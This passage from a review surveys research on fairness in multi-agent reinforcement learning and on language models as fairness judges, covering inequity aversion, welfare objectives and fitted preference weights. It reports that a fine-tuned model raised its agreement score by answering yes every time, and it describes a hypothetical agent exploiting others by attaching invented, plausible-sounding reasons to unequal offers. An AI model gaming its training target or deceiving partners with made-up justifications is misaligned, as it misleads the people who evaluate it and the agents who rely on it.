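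*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested the agents of Hughes and colleagues with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead made the agents stop eating, so only a weak penalty was usable. In Harvest, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's return averaged −1,935, equivalent to about 38 fines with no apples to offset them. The algorithm, maps and tuning differed from the original study's, and the Harvest group had seven agents, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the results show that a designer can't count on inequity aversion to produce cooperation.

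Mohamed and colleagues think the Cleanup agents misjudged who was ahead. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner, so they added an estimate of future rewards to each running score. They also no longer let agents see one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its situation and actions, then used what it had learned to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do.

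With both changes, all five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group in the study, whose agents saw the true rewards and valued the others' average reward, collected 1,530 apples. That was about 14% more than the fair group, but its poorest agent got nothing and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. The fair group scored 270 on Nash welfare, a measure based on the Nash product, and the productive group scored 70.

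The look-ahead worked only when agents could see the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15-square window, as in the original experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the estimates of future rewards showed inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

Inequity aversion has another problem when agents earn different rewards for the same action. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 per apple and five that earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did, and the inequity penalties made them stop moving. With a related method that rewards agents for matching the group's average, the low earners learned to target the high earners with a beam that temporarily removes an agent from the game.

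Demir and colleagues replaced each running score with its position in that agent's own range so far:

ê<sub>i</sub> = (e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup>)/(e<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup> − e<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup>)

They also let agents pass on estimates of one another's scores, so no agent needed to see everything, and allowed a heavier fairness weight for agents with more influence. Both types of agent then cooperated. But the new score can hide exclusion. If others have always kept an agent away from the apples, its maximum is low, so it may score 1 after eating a single apple. The formula also treats a permanent difference in earning power as fair, which many people would dispute.

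### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the agent's own reward with a formula for fairness and efficiency together:

r̂<sub>i</sub> = (ū/c)/(ε + |u<sub>i</sub>/ū − 1|)

In this formula, u<sub>i</sub> is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the average of u<sub>i</sub> across all agents, and c is the largest reward possible in one step. The numerator rises with the group's efficiency, and the denominator rises as u<sub>i</sub> moves away from ū. The constant ε, set to 0.1, prevents division by zero.

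Suppose four agents keep a single resource in constant use, so that ū is 0.25 and c is 1. An agent with the average amount scores 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. An agent with twice the average and an agent with nothing both score 0.25/1.1 = 0.23. People would hardly consider those two positions equally bad, so the formula is a tool for equalising rewards rather than a model of human judgement.

A single network had trouble learning when to take the resource and when to leave it. Jiang and Lu therefore trained several networks for each agent, one to pursue ordinary reward and the others to behave in varied ways, and a controller that switches between them. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. In a task where four agents shared one resource, the results were:

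| | Time in use | Variation between agents | Time for the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 96% | 1.57 | 0% |
| Inequity-averse agents | 72% | 0.69 | 4% |
| Fair-efficient reward, single network | 57% | 0.22 | 10% |
| Fair-efficient reward with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 18% |

The variation is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their mean, so 0 means equality. Fairness reduced efficiency slightly here, but it increased output in two other tasks. In the first, each of ten agents grew larger and faster with every target it caught. The fair agents caught 830 targets and the selfish ones 791, and the worst-off agent caught 79 in the fair group, compared with 1 in the selfish group. The second task was designed to make unequal production wasteful, since every product needed a part from each of five agents. The fair agents finished 48 products, while the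 selfish and inequity-averse groups each finished 19.

The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative than it looks because Jiang and Lu used parameter values (alpha = 5, beta = 0.05) that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for different games. They acknowledge that other values might have changed the results greatly.

### Adding fairness at the level of the group

Some recent methods start from a measure of group welfare instead of an individual's dislike of inequality. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus a weight times the sum of the others' logarithms. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20, so help for the poorest counts most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the weight reaches

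log(T/R)/log(R/S)

With the payoffs used earlier, that is log(5/3)/log(3), or 0.46. If the weight is 1, all agents maximise the Nash product, and De Jong and Tuyls's objection about agents built by outsiders applies again.

Kumar and Yeoh similarly object that fairness rewards in general assume agents will sacrifice their own utility, and that changing the reward may require extensive retraining. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), agents learn only to estimate what each action is worth to them in the long run. A central arbitrator collects these estimates, adjusts them for fairness and allocates the resources.

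Suppose two agents have received 10 and 4 so far, and the next item is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second. Giving it to the first agent produces the larger total. But suppose the arbitrator also considers unfairness, measured by the variance, which is now 9. Giving the item to the first agent raises the variance to 20.25, while giving it to the second lowers it to 4. With a weight of 10% on fairness, the scores are 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 11.25 ≈ 1.6 and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so the second agent gets the item. The full method also discourages well-off agents from taking items that would help others. Kumar and Yeoh report better results than strong alternatives in simulations of ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. The method needs an arbitrator that every agent obeys, and agents in an open system could exaggerate their estimates.

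A designer who uses a welfare measure also has to decide whether to apply it to each outcome or to the agents' expected payoffs. Suppose a coin flip gives one of two agents 10 and the other nothing, and the measure puts a weight of 0.7 on the lower payoff and 0.3 on the higher. Each outcome scores 3, but the expected payoffs of 5 and 5 score 5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using the expected payoffs. This agrees with the experiments in which people accepted a coin flip between equally deserving employees, but an agent that takes part only once has no later chance to make up for a loss.

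### Comparing trained agents with people

Most of these studies measure apples, output and equality, which are relevant to the aim of improving group results. Hughes and colleagues also ran a small test of whether their agents behave like people, using three games modelled on the Dictator Game. Two agents were in separate rooms with different numbers of apples. Depending on the game, an agent could press a button to give away its own apples, give the other agent extra apples without losing any of its own, or destroy the other agent's apples.

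Selfish agents never gained by pressing the button, and agents trained without inequity aversion behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to give apples away, even their own, and agents averse to being behind pressed it to destroy a richer agent's apples. The giving resembles human behaviour in the Dictator Game, where many people also give. But the giving button moved all the remaining apples at once, so the size of a gift is hard to compare with the 28% that people give on average.

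Mohamed and colleagues had two of five Cleanup agents value each apple at 2 instead of 1, so that equal shares would not bring equal benefits. Under every training method, those two ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the return. Whether people would call this fair probably depends on whether the higher value represents a need or a taste, the distinction that mattered in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's study.

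## Language models as fairness judges

A Cleanup agent that values each apple at 2 cannot represent whether the 2 reflects hunger or a taste for apples. A language model can take the difference into account if someone describes it in words. The description can also include promises, excuses or the hours each person worked, and designers don't have to decide in advance which of these need a variable.

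The drawback is that researchers can't look up a language model's standard of fairness. A designer can use an inequity-averse agent's alpha to calculate the smallest offer it will accept. A language model acquires its standard indirectly, from the text it learned to predict and from later training in how to answer people. Researchers therefore have to infer the standard by describing cases to the model and recording its answers, much as they would with a human participant. Those answers may depend on how a case is worded as well as on its facts.

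### The same questions for people and models

Han and colleagues put the treasure-sharing questions of Hosseini and colleagues to seven language models. They ran each model 150 times and matched every run to one of the 150 people in the original experiment, so the model saw the same ten questions in the same order and could refer back to its earlier answers. The questions came in five versions:

| Version | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
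|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Own | Keep your bundle or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Own and other people's | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Own and other people's | Keep your bundle or swap? |

As in the original experiment, keeping a bundle counted as judging it fair. The next table shows how often each model agreed with individual people and the percentage of bundles it judged fair. The participant valued every maximin-share bundle at less than a quarter of the treasure. In the last column, the participant always valued someone else's bundle more than her own.

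| | Year | Agreement | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 2024 | 67% | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 2025 | 63% | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2025 | 62% | 94% | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2026 | 61% | 100% | 47% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2025 | 60% | 96% | 48% | 0% | 5% |
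| Gemma-3-27B | 2025 | 56% | 74% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 55% | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% |

The models' agreement with people did not improve with size or reasoning ability. The smallest of the seven, Phi-4-14B, agreed with people most, ahead of the three with the most advanced reasoning (GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1). Most models were also stricter than people. They ranked the criteria in roughly the same order, but people accepted almost half of the maximin-share bundles, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted almost none. DeepSeek-70B was the exception, with acceptance rates close to people's across the criteria.

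Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagreed with one another. If three of four people accept a bundle, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75% of them. Judging by the published rates, a program that ignored the bundles, called every share acceptable and took every opportunity to swap would have matched people about 70% of the time, counting any swap as the same answer. All seven models did worse. They agreed with people most on very small and very large bundles, where people also agreed with one another, so they were least reliable on the bundles in between, where a designer would most want help.

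In version 5, participants could see how a swap would affect the other pirate. When a swap that benefited both sides was available, the models took one in at least 80% of cases and people in 48%. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the participant worse off, people made it in 17% of cases, Gemma-3-27B made it in 2%, and six models never did. The human figure is weak evidence of generosity, because it probably represents about 7 swaps out of 41 opportunities, and some of those may have been mistakes. Not all the models were more selfish than people. People made 72% of the available swaps that benefited only themselves, while four models made nearly all of them and DeepSeek-R1 made only 35%.

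### How the question changes the answer

People judged their bundle acceptable far more often than they kept it when they could swap. Gemini-2.5-Pro's two rates were nearly the same, with 28% of bundles judged acceptable and 26% kept. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern to people, judging 25% acceptable and keeping 46%.

Three of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the standard each one applied. When the models saw only their own bundle, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the allocation was envy-free. The standard therefore seems to depend on the form of the question, even when the question doesn't mention one. A second model largely agreed with the classification, though the written reasoning may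 not be the full cause of an answer.

Smaller changes also mattered. The models approved fewer bundles when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", or referred to the whole "allocation" instead of "your share". Changing the story usually made little difference, but there were large exceptions. For example, Phi-4-14B accepted every proportional share of a pirate treasure but only 27% of proportional shares of relief supplies divided among refugees. This could be a sensible response to need, since people also divide necessities differently from luxuries, but the human participants judged only the pirate version, so there are no human answers to compare with the model's in the refugee version.

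A sentence about the model's character could have an even larger effect. After Han and colleagues told Phi-4-14B that it was a selfish person, its acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100% to 3%. When they told Gemini-2.5-Pro that it was generous, its acceptance of bundles worth at least half the total fell from 100% to 37%. It also accepted 35% of the maximin-share bundles and 37% of those that were proportional only up to one good, all of which it had previously refused. A designer who adds a friendly personality to a negotiating agent may accidentally change its fairness standard.

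Han and colleagues then trained two models further (fine-tuning) on 1,190 human answers to bring their judgements closer to people's, and tested them on 310 answers to new questions. Phi-4-14B's agreement with people on acceptability questions rose, but only because it now answered yes every time. People had answered yes to 73% of these questions when they could see everyone's bundles, so a model could score well in training by answering yes regardless of the case. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. A larger set of human answers might work better, especially if the training target were the proportion of people who accept a bundle rather than a single answer.

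### Dividing goods among other people

A model with no stake in the outcome might judge differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide goods among other people. They used the problems Herreiner and Puppe had given to students, and put each one to each model 100 times. In their own introductory example, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25.

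| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equality |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Best for the worse-off person |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Largest total |

In conflicts of this kind, people often chose the equal division, but the models rarely proposed it unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions in 51% of its answers, compared with 44% for people. It tended to give each person one highly valued item and discard the rest if necessary. When a problem included money, people used it to even out the results. Of the four models, only GPT-4o did so.

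The models may have had more trouble finding equal divisions than recognising them. When Hosseini and Khanna listed possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. A designer who tested these models only by having them choose from a list would have overestimated how equally they divide things on their own. Newer models search through combinations much better, so the gap between what they propose and what they choose may be smaller.

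The models maximised total welfare unless they were explicitly asked to be fair. All four also changed their answers when they were one of the recipients, whereas people's answers did not change significantly.

### Fitting alpha, beta and similar weights

A designer could predict a language model's behaviour in new games if a few numbers could summarise its choices. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's parameters for Gemma-7B, a small model, from Ultimatum Games over 2 to 10 units of money. They report an alpha (aversion to being behind) of 0.454 and a beta (aversion to being ahead) of 0.542, so the model's choices appear to show more aversion to being ahead.

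These numbers do not describe the model's behaviour well. A responder with an alpha of 0.454 should refuse any offer below 24% of the total, yet Corazzini and colleagues write that the model accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an alpha of at most 0.125. The beta comes from the model's offers as a proposer, which averaged 46% to 48% in the versions with named male and female players. Like people's offers, these may reflect caution about refusals as well as a dislike of being ahead.

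Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether fitted weights carry over from one task to another. They studied three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) with this utility function:

U = (1/10) × {θ<sub>m</sub>[(1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)X + θ<sub>a</sub>Y] − θ<sub>eq</sub>|X − Y| + θ<sub>env</sub>E}

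X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. θ<sub>m</sub> is the weight on money, and θ<sub>a</sub> is the part of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. θ<sub>eq</sub> is the weight on the gap between X and Y. This weight is the same whether the model is ahead or behind, so the formula in effect assumes that alpha and beta are equal. Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead each model planned, how often it repeated its last choice and how often it chose at random, because a model that plans poorly can otherwise look selfish.

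They first estimated the weights from 15 sets of one-off choices, most of them established tests from research on people. They then re-estimated them from a Public Goods Game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about a shared resource that can run out. In the one-off choices, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own, so θ<sub>a</sub> was about 0.5, but in all three games θ<sub>a</sub> was close to zero.

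The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose each token paid into a pool returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token costs the model 0.5 and gives the partner 0.8, so if only these amounts matter, it contributes when

0.8θ<sub>a</sub> > 0.5(1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)

This requires a θ<sub>a</sub> above 0.38. Someone who tested the model with one-off choices would expect it to contribute, but in the game it would keep its money. The difference persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, so inequity aversion explained almost nothing about these models' default choices.

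Abels and colleagues induced an aversion to inequality by telling the models to care only about reducing the gap. θ<sub>eq</sub> then averaged 0.98 in the games, close to the intended value of 1. Finer instructions worked less well. Descriptions meant to produce a θ<sub>m</sub> of one third and one half led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The effect of an instruction also varied by game. When the models were told to care only about the environment, θ<sub>env</sub> was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the one about a shared resource.

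Weights from one game helped predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the model would follow its instructions perfectly. This stability is partly due to the study's design. Abels and colleagues compared 23 instructed characters that differed so sharply that even rough estimates would distinguish many of them. They also used only one wording for each game and character, and the results of Han and colleagues suggest that other wordings could shift the weights.

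Weights can even change within a game. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. Each agent's share was proportional to its bid, and it paid what it bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents and both bid 0.5, each gets half and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. The agents could not talk to each other, but they learned to keep their bids low. Yao and colleagues describe their behaviour with

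V<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>i</sub>Σπ<sub>j</sub> − (γ<sub>i</sub>/2)Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>)²

Here π is an agent's payoff (agent i has to estimate the others') and x is its bid. θ is the weight on other agents' payoffs, and γ is the weight on keeping bids similar. In the fitted rule, θ is proportional to the number of rounds left and drops sharply if another agent bids more than cooperation requires. With full information and no such overbidding, θ falls from 0.5 halfway through the game to 0 at the end, which no fixed alpha or beta could reproduce.

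The agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning, but Yao and colleagues had told them that lower bids would benefit everyone and that they should punish exploiters. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents moved to the selfish equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not whether they would choose one because it is fair.

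Competition in the instructions can have the opposite effect. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models choices such as 5 points for themselves and 7 for another model, or 4 for themselves and 1 for the other. With a beta of 0.3, an inequity-averse agent takes the second option only if its alpha is above 0.95. Some models gave up points to reduce another's advantage, while others maximised their own points. But *neuralFOMO* presented the task as a scored evaluation and told the models whether they were ahead or behind, so a model may have given up points simply to win.

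Language models can also reach outcomes similar to people's in a different way. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired agents running on Llama-3.3-70B in a task where two players jointly choose how much risk to take. Like people, the agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk. But they put an average weight of 0.21 on the partner's outcome, compared with 0.34 for people, and they didn't detectably respond to a concession with one of their own. The task didn't involve dividing resources, but a designer who counts on agents to return favours should check that they do.

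### Explanations and tone

Agents that communicate in words can explain their offers and can be polite or rude, whether or not the offers are equal. Organisational psychologists call this side of fairness interactional fairness. It consists of interpersonal fairness, or respectful treatment, and informational fairness, or honest and adequate explanations. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted questionnaires about these two qualities so that one agent can rate another's messages from 1 to 5. She treats the ratings as a property of the agents' behaviour and does not assume that the agents feel anything.

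In a small trial, one agent proposed how to split ten tokens and another accepted or refused. Binkyte varied whether the proposal was respectful or dismissive, whether it included a clear reason, whether the task was collaborative or competitive, and whether the split was 5/5, 6/4 or 7/3. She ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

The split had the most influence on the responding agents' decisions. They refused 7/3 almost every time, however politely the proposer explained it, and accepted 6/4 mainly when the message was both respectful and well justified. They usually accepted equal splits in collaborative tasks, but refused some because of the proposer's tone. One agent refused an equal split after the proposer implied that the agent's role was less important. A statistical model fitted to the decisions relied on the split and the tone in collaborative tasks, and on the split and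 the explanation in competitive ones.

Binkyte instructed the responding agents to assess tone and justification, which partly explains their sensitivity to both. The contrast between the two kinds of task is also based on only 60 decisions in each. Even so, the 6/4 result suggests a risk in open systems. A typical justification was that the proposer needed the tokens for three subtasks, a claim the responding agent could not check. An exploiter could learn to attach a polite and plausible reason to every unequal offer. The priority awareness model has the same weakness when agents exaggerate their priorities, but an agent can invent a reason more easily than it can exaggerate a priority that others have on record.

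### What people expect of a model acting for them

People may rate an agent's divisions lower than a person's even if the agent judges divisions exactly as people do. Participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's Dictator Game experiment considered an even split best from both people and language models, but they rated the model's even split 0.20 lower than the person's, on a scale from −1 to 1 where neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart. They also rated the model lower for every other gift from 0 to 7 pounds out of 10, with the largest gap, 0.21, at 4 pounds. The ratings did not differ significantly for gifts of 8 pounds or more.

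The effect is less than a third of a step on the scale, but it is awkward for a model based on norms. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a standard formula in which a person loses utility in proportion to the square of the distance between her behaviour and the norm:

u = x − γ(c − c*)² if c is below c*, and u = x otherwise

x is her payoff, c is how much she cooperates, c* is the norm, and γ is how much she cares about the norm. If the norm is an even split for both people and language models, a judge who looked only at the distance from the norm would rate them equally. To predict the ratings, a model also needs to represent who made the decision.

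In the Ultimatum Game, people rated refusing an offer 0.12 to 0.17 higher when it came from a language model rather than a person, but only if the offer was generous (6 or more out of 10). It is hard to see why, since refusing leaves both sides with nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou had also expected people to object to a language model refusing a person's offer, but found no significant difference overall. If these judgements also hold in real dealings, an owner risks less disapproval by letting a model accept or refuse offers than by letting it decide how much to give.

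### The three requirements, and help from explicit rules

De Jong and Tuyls wanted a fairness model to be based on game theory, to be usable in agents' computations, and to support the methods people use to keep one another fair. A language model can play almost any game described to it, but it does not come with a utility function from which a designer could derive its behaviour. Fitted weights partly fill this gap if the designer estimates them in games similar to the one the agent will play.

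Getting a verdict from a language model is easy, even in cases where Rabin's model would need beliefs about beliefs, but learning from the verdicts is harder. When Gemini-2.5-Pro saw only its own bundle, it accepted every share worth at least a quarter of the total and almost nothing below that. If the total is 236, it would probably refuse both 40 and 57, so an allocation program that learns by small adjustments would get no sign that 57 is closer to acceptable. The same flat region caused trouble for de Jong and colleagues' bargaining agents. People's acceptance rates fall more gradually as the share shrinks, so an average of many human answers would give such a program more to learn from.

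A language model can use the human methods of refusing, punishing or leaving if its instructions allow it. But the models in the punishment experiments did not punish the way people do. The stricter models in Han and colleagues' study would turn down many shares that their owners would have accepted, and an owner who lost a good deal this way would gain nothing in return.

Some of these problems might be easier to manage if the language model did only part of the work. For example, it could extract the hours from two colleagues' messages about their work, and an explicit rule could then divide the money in proportion to those hours. If they worked 20 and 10 hours and have 300 euros to share, the rule gives them 200 and 100 euros. Both colleagues can check the extracted hours and the calculation, and rewording a message affects the result only if it changes the extracted hours. If the model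 extracts 15 hours instead of 20, the first colleague gets 180 euros and can trace the error to the extracted hours.

None of the experiments described here tests that arrangement. The closest evidence is Hosseini and Khanna's finding that two models chose equal divisions from a list much more consistently than they produced them. This suggests another arrangement, in which an ordinary program generates the possible allocations and the language model chooses among them. In both arrangements, somebody still has to verify what the recipients say about themselves. If the first colleague claims 40 hours and nobody checks, she will receive 240 euros under an accurate reading and a proportional rule, whether or not she worked those hours.
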